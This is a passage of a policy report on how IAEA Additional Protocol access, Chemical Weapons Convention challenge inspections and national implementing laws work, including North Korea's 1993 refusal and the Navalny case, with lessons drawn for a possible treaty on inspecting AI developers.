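IAEA inspectors may selectively request access to a nuclear site, a declared uranium mine, or certain places with exempted material or waste to confirm that the state is not hiding nuclear material or activities. They do not need to suspect anything. To visit a laboratory or factory away from a nuclear site, or a place the state never declared, they must have a question about whether the state's declaration is correct and complete, or have found an inconsistency in it. They may also visit a closed facility to confirm that the state has taken it out of use.

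The Agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of access. If inspectors are on a site for an ordinary inspection or to check a facility's design, they can ask to see any other place on the site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. For example, inspectors at a research reactor who notice new power cables leading to a building that the state has described as a store could enter it the same morning.

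The boundary of a site therefore matters, and the state draws it. The protocol limits the scope for abuse by requiring the state to include buildings that provide essential services to the facility, such as waste stores. A state could still draw the boundary as tightly as the definition permits, and inspectors would then have to give 24 hours' notice and raise a specific question to visit a building just outside it.

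The Agency must give written notice stating the reasons for the visit and the activities planned. If it has a question or finds an inconsistency, it must let the state explain before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Visits take place during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and state officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they do not slow them down.

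A state can also obstruct inspections by objecting to the inspectors. Under INFCIRC/153, the Agency needs the state's consent to each inspector it proposes. The protocol instead treats an inspector as accepted unless the state objects within three months. The state must then issue a visa within a month, valid for at least a year and for repeated entry. Without the visa rule, a state could delay an inspection for weeks by processing paperwork slowly, even when the Agency has to give only 24 hours' notice.

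### What inspectors may do once inside

Article 6 contains a separate list of permitted activities for each type of place.

On a nuclear site, inspectors may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and apply seals. At mines and places with declared material they may also count and measure the material and examine records of its quantity, origin and use. At a factory that makes centrifuge parts, they may examine production and shipping records that are relevant to safeguards.

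At a place the Agency has chosen itself, inspectors may at first take only environmental samples. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples do not settle the question. Laboratory analysis can take weeks, so the process is much slower than the 24 hours' notice suggests.

None of the lists of permitted activities in Article 6 includes questioning staff. Inspectors do talk to the people who show them around, but the protocol does not oblige staff to answer. An agreement on AI that copied Article 6 would leave out interviews, which METR's investigators relied on at OpenAI.

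### Managed access

Nuclear plants have secrets that inspectors do not need to know. An inspector who studied the inside of an advanced centrifuge, for example, could take home knowledge that would help another country build a bomb. Article 7 therefore lets a state ask for managed access to stop the spread of information useful for making weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The state can tell the Agency in its declaration where it expects to ask for this.

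Managed access can mean covering a machine, switching off computer screens or keeping inspectors to an agreed route. The arrangements must still let the Agency do what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared material or activities. If a sheet hides the only part of a machine that would show what it is for, the inspectors have to get the same information another way, for example by swabbing the floor beneath the machine.

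It is harder to inspect an AI model without exposing sensitive information. A swab can show that a centrifuge has enriched uranium without showing how the centrifuge works. A few AI tests are similarly limited, such as checking whether a model is lying by using a single layer of its activations. But to measure a model's most dangerous capabilities, an evaluator usually has to elicit them, and the test itself then produces the sensitive information.

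Only the state can request managed access, so a company that wants to protect its designs has to persuade its government to ask for it.

### Where the duty to give access softens

The duty to provide access is strictest for declared nuclear sites, mines and decommissioned facilities. Article 5 requires the state to let inspectors into these places and allows no alternative to access, although managed access may still limit what inspectors see.

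If a state is "unable" to give inspectors access to a declared research laboratory or equipment factory away from nuclear sites, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means, without delay. The same applies to places the IAEA chooses itself, where the state may also offer a neighbouring location. If a factory owner refused entry, for example, the state might offer shipping records or let inspectors take samples outside the fence.

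The protocol does not define "unable". A government could plausibly say it was unable to give access if its constitution required a warrant to search private property and a judge refused one. A government that simply did not want inspectors there could say the same, and the Agency would have to work out whether it was true. If the state offers a poor substitute for access, the Agency can treat the question as unresolved and take it to the Board, but the state has not clearly broken the agreement by refusing access.

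The duty is therefore weakest in the places the protocol was written to reach, since a state is unlikely to put a secret programme on a declared site. Supporters can answer that a refusal is informative, and that environmental samples from the next street may be enough to expose a hidden plant. Both arguments are strong for nuclear material, which leaves physical traces. Training an AI model leaves far less evidence outside the building, apart from heat and electricity use, and neither reveals what the model can do.

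### Special inspections

INFCIRC/153 has included a stronger tool, the special inspection, from the start. The Agency can call for one if it considers that the state's information, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, is not enough for the Agency to do its job. This can involve more inspections than the agreement normally allows, or access to additional information and places.

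The Agency and the state must first consult, and access to additional places requires the state's agreement. A state that disagrees can take the dispute to the Board and then to three arbitrators. The Board can still override a refusal. If it decides that an action by the state is "essential and urgent" to verify that nuclear material has not gone into weapons, it can call on the state to act without delay, even while arbitration is under way.

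If the IAEA still cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons, its Board can report the state to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council. The state cannot take that finding to arbitration. Under its statute, the IAEA can also cut off technical assistance and suspend the state's membership rights. It cannot impose fines or enter sites by force.

### North Korea's refusal in 1993

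North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement entered into force only in April 1992. In May it reported its nuclear material, and inspectors began checking the report. The sites it opened included a plant at Yongbyon for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, a process called reprocessing. North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990.

The inspectors took samples of North Korea's plutonium and waste, and by July the results contradicted what the country had declared. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains that the plutonium and the waste did not match each other, and that neither matched the declared history of the fuel. North Korea might have reprocessed other fuel and kept the plutonium. The Agency could not tell whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms, and a bomb takes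 only a few kilograms.

Old reprocessing waste could have settled the question, and the Agency suspected that two undeclared sites at Yongbyon held some. In September 1992 North Korea let officials briefly visit one of them, a building under military control. It appeared to have a single storey, but later information indicated another level underground. North Korea refused a second visit, arguing that the sites were military and that the Agency had relied on information from a third party, namely satellite photographs from the United States. The Agency replied that a military site was not exempt if there was reason to think it relevant, and that its doubts had begun with its own samples.

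On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection of both sites. The Board declared access "essential and urgent" on 25 February and gave North Korea a month. On 10 March North Korea put off its answer, citing an American and South Korean military exercise and a "state of semi war". Two days later it announced that it was leaving the NPT.

North Korea was still bound by its safeguards agreement after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because withdrawal takes three months and the agreement lasts as long as membership. Blix kept asking for the inspection and offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets that would not weaken it. On 1 April, 51 days after the request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

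The Security Council could have imposed sanctions, but any of its five permanent members could have vetoed them. Its resolution of 11 May called on North Korea to comply with its agreement and asked Blix to continue consultations (United Nations, 1993). WISE, an anti-nuclear organisation, reported at the time that North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect.

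The Agency never carried out the special inspection. In 1994 the United States negotiated its own deal, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal put off full inspections for years. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, left the NPT in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

The procedure produced a clear public finding within two months because ordinary inspections had already given the Agency samples that contradicted North Korea's declaration. Without those samples, North Korea's refusal to open two military buildings would have been much easier to defend. The finding also gave other governments an agreed basis for negotiations, which froze the plutonium programme for several years. But North Korea still kept inspectors out of both buildings, and it gained bargaining power by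 threatening to leave the treaty.

The IAEA was wary of special inspections afterwards. When Syria refused follow-up visits connected with a building that Israel had bombed in 2007, the Agency did not call for one. Its Board still found Syria in non-compliance in 2011.

### Who has accepted the protocol

At the end of 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force and another 12 had signed one but not brought it into force, according to the James Martin Center. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026. Iran has signed a protocol but not brought it into force, although it applied it provisionally for some years.

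Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria had not signed an Additional Protocol. Argentina and Brazil can both enrich uranium, and Egypt is building its first nuclear power station. All five accept ordinary inspections under comprehensive agreements, so the Agency can check their declarations but has much weaker rights to look for anything they have not declared. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 47 states in this position at the end of 2024. North Korea, Israel and Pakistan have no protocol either.

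In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The count of activities combines inspections, checks of facility design and complementary access, so it does not show how often inspectors used their rights under the protocol.

Even with those rights, the Agency takes a long time to reach its "broader conclusion" that all the nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use, including any that the state might have hidden. For 2025 it reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 with both agreements in force. It could not reach the conclusion for Ukraine because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some of the declared material.

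### Comparison with the European Commission's powers over AI developers

The IAEA can gain access to a building much faster than the European Commission can gain access to an AI model, but the Commission has direct legal power over the company.

| | IAEA under the Additional Protocol | European Commission under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must give access | The state | The developer |
| Notice | 24 hours, or two hours on a site that inspectors are already visiting | The Commission sets the time limit in each decision |
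| Scope | Buildings, samples and some records | Documents and the model, including its weights, but not premises |
| Consequence of refusal | A finding by the Board and a report to the Security Council | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Short notice would also be less useful to an AI inspector. A state that has 24 hours to clean a building will probably miss some particles of uranium, but a developer could delete logs in minutes. An AI agreement that used the IAEA's notice periods would therefore also need to require developers to preserve records long before an inspector asked to see them.

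## How a chemical weapons challenge inspection works

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can have international inspectors sent at short notice to any place on another member's territory to settle a suspicion of cheating. Each member accepts these challenge inspections by joining. An IAEA special inspection, by contrast, can go ahead only if the state agrees or the Agency's Board overrides its refusal. The rules for challenge inspections are in Article IX of the convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and Part X of its Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

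Only a member state can start a challenge inspection, not the OPCW, whose inspectors would carry it out, according to *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, a law journal article. The state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-member Executive Council at the same time. It must name the country to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of site, and the suspected breach, and give "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive.

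The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but only if three-quarters of all its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

### Nine days at a pesticide plant

Suppose country A suspects that a private pesticide plant in country B is secretly making a nerve agent. A requests a challenge inspection at noon on a Monday, and the inspectors land in B 24 hours later. The table gives the latest time the rules allow for each step.

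| Deadline | Hours after landing | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 1 pm | | The Director-General acknowledges the request |
| Monday, midnight | | The Council's time to stop the inspection runs out, and B learns which site A has chosen |
| Tuesday, noon | 0 | The inspectors land |
| Tuesday, midnight | 12 | B starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Wednesday, noon | 24 | B accepts the perimeter A has drawn or proposes another |
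| Wednesday, midnight | 36 | The inspectors reach the site |
| Saturday, midnight | 108 | B gives access inside the perimeter |
| Wednesday, noon | 192 | The inspectors finish, after at most 84 hours |

The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors are due to land. The inspection can last up to 84 hours from the moment they get access, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it.

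The longest delay comes from negotiating the perimeter. A's perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any buildings and may not cut through a security fence. If B objects, the perimeter it proposes must include everything inside A's and should normally run close to it. The inspectors and B can negotiate for up to 72 hours after the team reaches the site. If they have not agreed by then, B's perimeter stands. These 72 hours and the 36 hours for reaching the site make up the 108 hours. Objecting gains B time and keeps the inspectors' outer position further away, but B must still give access inside A's perimeter.

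During the talks, the inspectors can film and log traffic at the exits, check departing vehicles, and sample air, soil and waste water in a band up to 50 metres wide around the site. They may not search people who leave, or their private cars, so a chemist could remove a small vial but not something as large as a reactor. The same gap would matter far more at an AI developer, where an employee could carry the model weights out on a drive or send them over a network.

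If B had already declared the plant as a producer of certain chemicals on the convention's lists, the inspectors would have to reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing. The briefing and discussion of their plan could then last no more than three hours, so they would be inside by 3 pm on Wednesday. The longer time limits would still apply if the plant had declared only ordinary organic chemicals.

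### What the plant can cover up, and what B must offer instead

Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with B over how much access they get to each building. This is managed access, as in nuclear inspections, but the convention defines it in more detail.

If the owner has a secret process for making weedkiller, staff can take papers off the desks, cover equipment and control panels, and log off the computers. B can ask the inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of visiting them all, and in exceptional cases it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products, so that the tests do not reveal the recipe.

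The limit on sampling could hide a real breach, because the lists leave out many poisons. One is epibatidine, a frog toxin that five European governments say killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison in 2024. To look for it, inspectors would have to argue that a wider test is justified because managed access protects only information unrelated to chemical weapons.

B may keep the inspectors out of a room to protect national security, or because its constitution restricts searches of private property, for example by requiring a warrant. It must then make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion some other way. It could lift part of a cover, let the inspectors look in from the doorway, or let them swab the drain outside. B cannot lawfully keep them out of the site altogether. The IAEA's Additional Protocol is less strict about private factories.

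The convention's general rules also let inspectors interview staff, with state officials present, which the protocol does not.

An AI agreement could not simply copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of measures for protecting sensitive information, which includes logging off computers. Chemical inspectors lose little when the computers are logged off, since much of their evidence is in pipes and drains, but nearly all the evidence at an AI developer's offices is on the computers.

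The inspectors send the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base and a final report within 30 days of the inspection. The final report must assess how much access and cooperation the inspectors received, so every member learns if B refused access. The Council then considers whether B broke the convention and whether A abused its right to request an inspection. If A did, the Council can consider making it pay some of the cost.

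If B is at fault, the members can together suspend some of its rights, or refer a grave case to the UN. Only the Security Council can impose binding measures, as the Russian news outlet Meduza notes in *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, and Russia has a veto there. The convention therefore makes it much easier to start an inspection than to punish a state that obstructs one.

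### Why an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects

Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, three-quarters of the Council's 41 members. The inspection goes ahead if at least 11 members vote against stopping it, abstain or stay away. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the Council and the threshold stays at 31, nine of the other 39 members are enough to let the inspection go ahead.

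By contrast, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, requires at least 30 of the 51 members of its council to vote for an on-site inspection, so 22 members can block one by voting against it or abstaining. Under the 1972 treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons, a state that suspects a breach can only complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself.

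The difference seems to have affected the Navalny case. Epibatidine clearly falls under the biological weapons treaty, and the five governments said Russia had broken both treaties, but they took the matter only to the OPCW. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) attributes the choice to the OPCW's developed system of investigation, which Russia cannot directly control. Meduza suggests another reason, that a complaint to the Security Council would have revealed all the evidence to Russia.

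Letting inspections go ahead by default suits the chemical industry because most treaty members have chemical plants, so any of them might request an inspection or be inspected. Leading AI developers are in very few countries. If any member of an AI treaty could start an inspection, the United States and China would be the usual targets and would gain less from inspecting other members. They would probably push for a veto or for a rule that members must vote to approve each inspection before it starts.

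### Why no member has asked for one

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms this for 1997 to July 2025, Meduza reported the same in 2026, and no request had become public by early December.

The best-documented explanation for states' reluctance to request a challenge inspection is the risk that it would find nothing, which would embarrass the accuser and help the accused. After Navalny survived an earlier poisoning in 2020 with the Soviet-era nerve agent Novichok, Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University told RFE/RL that he did not think the accusers would demand an inspection, because Russia had had plenty of time to clean the sites (*In Aftermath Of Navalny Poisoning, Chemical-Weapons Group Tiptoes Toward Unprecedented Step*). Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official,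 made a similar point to Meduza about epibatidine, saying an ordinary laboratory could have produced it and then been cleaned.

The accusing state may also have secrets to protect. It may have to rely on a spy or an intercepted message to choose the right building, and Koblentz asked whether using such intelligence would expose its source.

Fear of retaliation is a plausible reason for not requesting an inspection, but it is harder to document because governments rarely explain requests they did not make. Any member that requests an inspection of a rival's military laboratory can expect a request in return. By 2002, for example, the United States had accused other members without asking for an inspection, while Cuba accused the United States of breaches at its Guantanamo Bay base.

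A member can also take the gentler step, under Article IX, of asking the Council to obtain clarification from another member, which must reply within ten days. If the requesting member finds the reply inadequate, it can ask for more clarification, and the Council can have a group of experts examine the evidence. If the matter is still unresolved after 60 days, the requesting member can ask for a special session of all the members.

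Governments have asked other members for clarification several times. In October 2021, 45 members asked Russia about Navalny, including why it had not accepted the OPCW's usual terms for a visit. Russia replied with questions of its own and more than 230 pages of mostly old correspondence, according to the Arms Control Association's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*. In 2025 several African states, including Chad and Mauritania, asked Sudan for clarification after the United States found that chemical weapons had been used there.

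On 5 March 2026 the five European governments made a formal request about Navalny's death, and the Council forwarded it to Russia the same day, as the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records. Russia answered on 13 March, and France wrote to the Council again on 4 May, 60 days after the request, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). In the pesticide example, A would have had the final inspection report well within 60 days.

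The OPCW has also sent ad hoc missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Britain and Germany. These can be more useful than a challenge inspection when someone has already used a poison, because the evidence is in the victims and at the scene. OPCW laboratories confirmed Novichok in the British and German cases without anyone entering Russia. But these missions do not show who made the poison or where, and identifying the attacker can take years. An OPCW team did not publish its findings on an October 2016 attack in Syria until January 2026.

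No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, mostly for two reasons. Ad hoc missions can establish whether chemical weapons were used, and a state that suspects secret production seldom has enough evidence to risk a false public accusation. Fear of retaliation may well matter too, but the other two reasons don't depend on it.

### Routine inspections of chemical plants

Inspectors visit private chemical plants regularly, even when no one has accused them of a violation. States declare their plants, the OPCW selects some of them, and inspectors check that each plant's activities match its declaration. In the years just before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 of these inspections a year. For a plant that makes ordinary organic chemicals, inspectors give five days' notice and stay for at most a day.

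The British figures show how thin the coverage is. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), British industrial sites received 149 inspections between 1998 and 2025, or about five a year. The numbers for recent years are:

| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
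| 6 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 3 |

All three visits in 2025 were to plants that make ordinary organic chemicals, a category in which 66 British organisations filed declarations. At that rate, inspectors would visit a given plant about once every 22 years. They took samples at only one of the three. All the British inspections that year ended with no issues left unresolved.

Routine visits cause little friction because they embarrass nobody and give the plant days to prepare. For the same reasons, they are unlikely to catch a careful cheat. They also cover only the sites a state has declared, and inspectors can reach an undeclared site against the state's wishes only through a challenge inspection.

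### Whether an unused power still deters

Defenders of challenge inspections can argue that a state planning to cheat cannot be sure the power will stay unused. A state that built a nerve-agent factory would have to assume that a rival could get inspectors to the site's perimeter within about three days, and large-scale production is hard to hide in that time. The threat may also make states take requests for clarification more seriously. In 2026 Russia replied within the ten days allowed, although it may only have wanted to put its case on record.

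Sceptics point to cases in which no country requested an inspection. Some officials and analysts were already warning in 2002 that the power would lose credibility unless a country used it soon. Syria used chemical weapons repeatedly after joining the convention in 2013. After an attack there in 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead.

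The sceptics are probably right about small quantities made for assassinations. After two poisonings of Navalny and one in Britain, Russia's accusers each time chose a milder response than a challenge inspection. Whether the threat of inspection deters governments from building large factories is an open question, since a programme that a government decided not to start leaves no evidence.

The OPCW's ability to act quickly is also in doubt. By May 2025, 51 members had not told it where inspectors should enter the country, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full, and planned to pause operations in December. The convention lets a state ask the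 Director-General whether inspectors are ready before it files a request, and a state that asked in December might have been told to wait.

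## How national law turns treaty inspection rights into duties for firms

A treaty binds states, not firms, so the owner of a private chemical plant can turn OPCW inspectors away until the state passes a law requiring the owner to admit them. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore requires every member to adopt the laws it needs to carry out the convention, especially criminal laws, and to report them to the OPCW, according to *National Implementation Measures* by VERTIC, a London non-profit that helps governments draft such laws. Each member must also have a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW on its behalf.

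Passing the national laws that implement a treaty can take years. The Chemical Weapons Convention bound the United States from April 1997, but Congress did not pass a statute to implement it until October 1998, and the President divided the work among departments in June 1999. OPCW inspectors first entered an American commercial plant in 2000.

### Why American law requires a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and courts apply it to factories and offices as well as homes. A treaty cannot override the Constitution, so Congress could not give foreign inspectors an unrestricted right to enter these places.

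The leading case, *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), concerns workplace safety. A 1970 statute let federal inspectors search workplaces for hazards without a warrant. In 1975, the owner of Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho, refused to let an inspector into the working area. The US Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed a warrant, but that the government could get one without showing that the firm had probably broken the law. The government only has to show that it chose the firm under reasonable standards set by Congress or an agency, such as a neutral plan for visiting a share of the firms in each industry.

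The ruling left room for some inspections without a warrant. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld such inspections of mines, whose owners know that inspectors will come regularly. But in a 2015 case about hotel guest registers, the court counted only four industries that had qualified for this exception: alcohol, guns, mining and scrapyards. An AI developer could argue strongly that its industry does not belong on that list.

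### Chemical inspections under the 1998 act

The State Department is the US National Authority under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. When the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) announces a routine inspection, the department must send the plant written notice within six hours, or as soon as possible after that (22 U.S.C. § 6724). The notice names the inspectors and explains why the OPCW chose the plant. For a challenge inspection, the department decides when to notify the plant and must pass on the accusing state's evidence or reasons.

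The government must then ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the Commerce Department asks a judge for a warrant, normally without the owner present. Section 6725 of the U.S. Code sets a different standard for each type of inspection.

For a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant of the kind *Barlow's* allows. The government must show, among other things, that the plant has to report to it and that the OPCW chose the plant by the convention's normal procedures. The judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant if the government's sworn statement covers the required points, so an owner who refuses consent can do little more than delay the inspection.

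For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the act. The convention requires much less of the accusing state. A single American judge could therefore refuse entry to inspectors even though the votes of 30 of the Executive Council's 41 members would not be enough to stop the inspection. The judge would also have to decide quickly, because the government must give access inside the perimeter within five days of learning which site the accuser has chosen.

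No court has decided whether a foreign government's satellite photograph, or a tip from its unnamed spy, is probable cause, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Congress may have gone further than the Constitution required by demanding probable cause, since under *Barlow's* evidence of a violation can also justify an administrative warrant. But an inspection that looks for proof of a serious crime resembles a police search, which may justify the stricter standard.

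Section 6723 requires an FBI agent to accompany each visit, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Staff of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not attend, presumably so that owners do not fear fines for unrelated violations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leads and hosts the visits to declared plants, under its rules on *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*. The President may object to an inspector as a risk to national security or to the country's "economic well-being", and courts cannot review the objection.

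Under section 6761 of the U.S. Code, anyone who wilfully refuses or obstructs an authorised inspection faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, before later inflation adjustments. A knowing violation is also a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, and section 6762 lets federal courts order the owner to comply. Since the act allows owners to withhold consent, these penalties presumably apply only once the government has a warrant.

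### Trade secrets, samples and the President's refusal

The act lets a company sue the United States if an international inspector takes or reveals its confidential information (section 6713 of the U.S. Code). The company must give a year's notice before suing, and during that year the government tries to obtain redress by diplomacy or other means. In court, the company must first present enough evidence to support its claim, and the government then has to disprove it. The government cannot claim immunity.

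If the United States has to pay, it must impose sanctions for at least ten years on the inspector and on any foreign company that knowingly helped. An inspector who leaks secrets can also go to prison for up to five years.

The act also bars inspectors from examining research, pricing, personnel or patent data unless the convention requires it. No sample may leave the United States for analysis. Under the convention, the OPCW normally sends samples to at least two laboratories it has approved, which may be in different countries. Some of these laboratories are American, so samples can still be analyzed, but other states would have to trust American laboratories to test samples from an American plant. The ban on sending samples abroad began as a condition the Senate attached when it approved the convention in 1997.

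Section 6727 goes much further by letting the President refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if it "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The convention does not let a state bar inspectors from a site entirely, so a presidential refusal could be legal under US law and still break the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. The section names no one who can overrule the President, and any other member could write the same power into its own law.

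### Nuclear inspections under the 2006 act

The United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act of 2006 applies the same basic procedure to the IAEA's complementary access. Section 8121 of the U.S. Code forbids any such visit without the US government's authorisation. The owner receives written notice and may refuse consent for any reason or no reason.

The government then needs only an administrative warrant, even when the IAEA suspects that something is wrong. To get one under section 8123 of the U.S. Code, it can either point to specific evidence that a firm's report is incorrect or incomplete, or show that it chose the site under a neutral general plan. The penalty for obstruction is the same $25,000 a day. The act has no compensation scheme like the one for chemical plants, but it exempts the information from disclosure under freedom-of-information law.

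The protocol allows inspectors to give only two hours' notice before entering another building on a nuclear site, which is rarely enough time to get a warrant. The act allows entry in these cases without consent or a warrant, but only "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment". Congress thus left the courts to decide whether such entry is constitutional. The government would have a fairly good case, because nuclear sites are at least as heavily regulated as mines.

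The act is much stricter about environmental samples. Under section 8153 of the U.S. Code, inspectors may not take them at places the IAEA chooses unless the President reports to Congress that the sampling is necessary to improve the Agency's ability to detect secret nuclear work in countries without nuclear weapons. Under section 8154, setting a good example is not a valid reason. Inspectors have to begin with samples at these places, so they can do almost nothing there without this report.

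The national security exclusion also differs from the one for chemical plants. Section 8161 keeps inspectors away from Defense and Energy Department sites of "direct national security significance". According to the U.S. Code, the US protocol itself contains a national security exclusion, so using it does not break the agreement.

### Simpler laws in Britain and Ireland

Under section 25 of Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, the Secretary of State, a government minister, may authorise a routine or challenge inspection without a judge's approval. The authorisation must describe the area, specify the type of inspection and name the inspectors. Within that area, it gives them the rights of "access, entry and unobstructed inspection" that the convention's Verification Annex confers. Section 26 creates offences connected with inspections.

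The British act brings the treaty's rights into national law by reference, while the American act sets out its own procedures and exceptions. The operator of a British plant therefore has fewer grounds for refusing something the treaty allows. A British court could still review a minister's decision, but an inspection can start without that review.

This arrangement gives the firm less protection, because the minister who approves the search belongs to the government that wants to keep its treaty promises. It has caused little visible trouble during routine visits to British plants, but nobody knows how well it would work in a challenge inspection of a company with good lawyers.

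Ireland's *Chemical Weapons Act, 1997* is a compromise between the two approaches. An authorised officer may enter a place that is subject to a challenge inspection, but may use reasonable force only with a warrant. When the owner cooperates, the inspection can therefore go ahead without waiting for a judge.

### How many states have passed these laws

By 31 July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, 166 of its 193 members had reported some implementing legislation, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The other 27 had reported none, though 25 of them had told the OPCW about a draft. The OPCW counts 130 members as having all the "initial measures", which include definitions, bans, criminal penalties and a National Authority.

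The figure of 130 is a misleading measure of inspectors' rights because the initial measures do not include a duty to let inspectors in. The OPCW lists that duty among the additional measures, which apply to states with plants they must declare. The table shows how many members reported having each type of law in full.

| | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All initial measures | 107 | 130 |
| Access to facilities and other inspection powers | 95 | 118 |
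| Support for inspectors from operators and staff | 95 | 119 |
| Protection of confidential information | 94 | 127 |

Another 12 members had partial rules on access to facilities in 2025, and 63 had none on record. Many of those 63 may have no chemical plants to declare, so they seldom or never receive routine inspections. But they are still open to challenge inspections, and without access rules an owner could refuse entry and the government would have no established way to respond.

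These figures probably make members' laws look somewhat more complete than they are, because they rely on self-reporting. In 2025, 136 members answered the OPCW's request for updates, and the OPCW generally left the others' status unchanged. Some members lack complete information about their own laws. The number of members with full access rules grew by only about two a year from 2013. At that rate, the remaining 75 would need almost four decades to adopt them.

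Members are even slower to update their lists of controlled chemicals. In June 2020 the convention's strictest list changed for every member. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm for only 82 members that the change had taken effect in their national law. Some national laws refer directly to the convention's list, while others copy it and may need an amendment each time it changes.

### What an AI inspection statute would need

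Relatively few countries would need to pass implementing laws for an AI inspection treaty to cover the leading developers, but those laws would have to be much better than the average law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each should define the firms it covers by a rule that can change quickly, such as a reference to the treaty's current threshold for training compute. Legislators may object that an international body could then widen a domestic criminal law without their vote. These laws should also cover cloud companies that store a developer's weights or logs, since inspectors may need their cooperation.

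A firm's duty to admit inspectors matters more for its models and records, which inspectors can examine remotely, than for its buildings. In the United States, remote examination might not require a warrant. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), a case about hotel guest records, the Supreme Court held that a business must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand for its records before it is punished for refusing. A statute could provide that review within days.

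Copying the chemical act's exceptions would seriously weaken AI inspections, however. AI inspectors mostly need research data, which the 1998 act excludes unless the convention requires it. A ban on samples leaving the country could become a ban on sending test transcripts abroad. A penalty of $25,000 a day is about $9 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford. The July version of the FRONTIER Act proposed a maximum daily penalty 40 times as high.

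Section 6712 of the chemical act prohibits the government from making companies waive constitutional rights related to the convention in return for a federal contract. If Congress copied it for AI, it would also weaken the government's bargaining power, because officials could not, for example, require a developer that wanted defence contracts to agree in advance to inspections without a warrant.

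The law would also have to name the national authority that accompanies inspectors. In the United States this might be the Commerce Department, which already hosts chemical inspections and employs people who test AI models. But the department also administers export controls, including the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models. American export rules have exceptions for some official IAEA and OPCW inspection work. Without a similar exception for AI inspectors, the department could order a developer to admit inspectors while forbidding it to show them the model.

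National security would probably be the hardest part to negotiate, because American officials already treat the strongest models as security risks. A power like the one in section 6727 would let a President exclude inspectors from every leading American developer, and other states would then have little reason to admit inspectors themselves. If the exclusion were written into the treaty, as in the US Additional Protocol, the other parties would at least know in advance what inspectors could not see. They could insist on a narrow exclusion, for example one limited to models that armed forces run on their own computers. The Senate might not approve a treaty with so little room to refuse inspections, given the conditions it attached to the chemical convention.

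## Refused access in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

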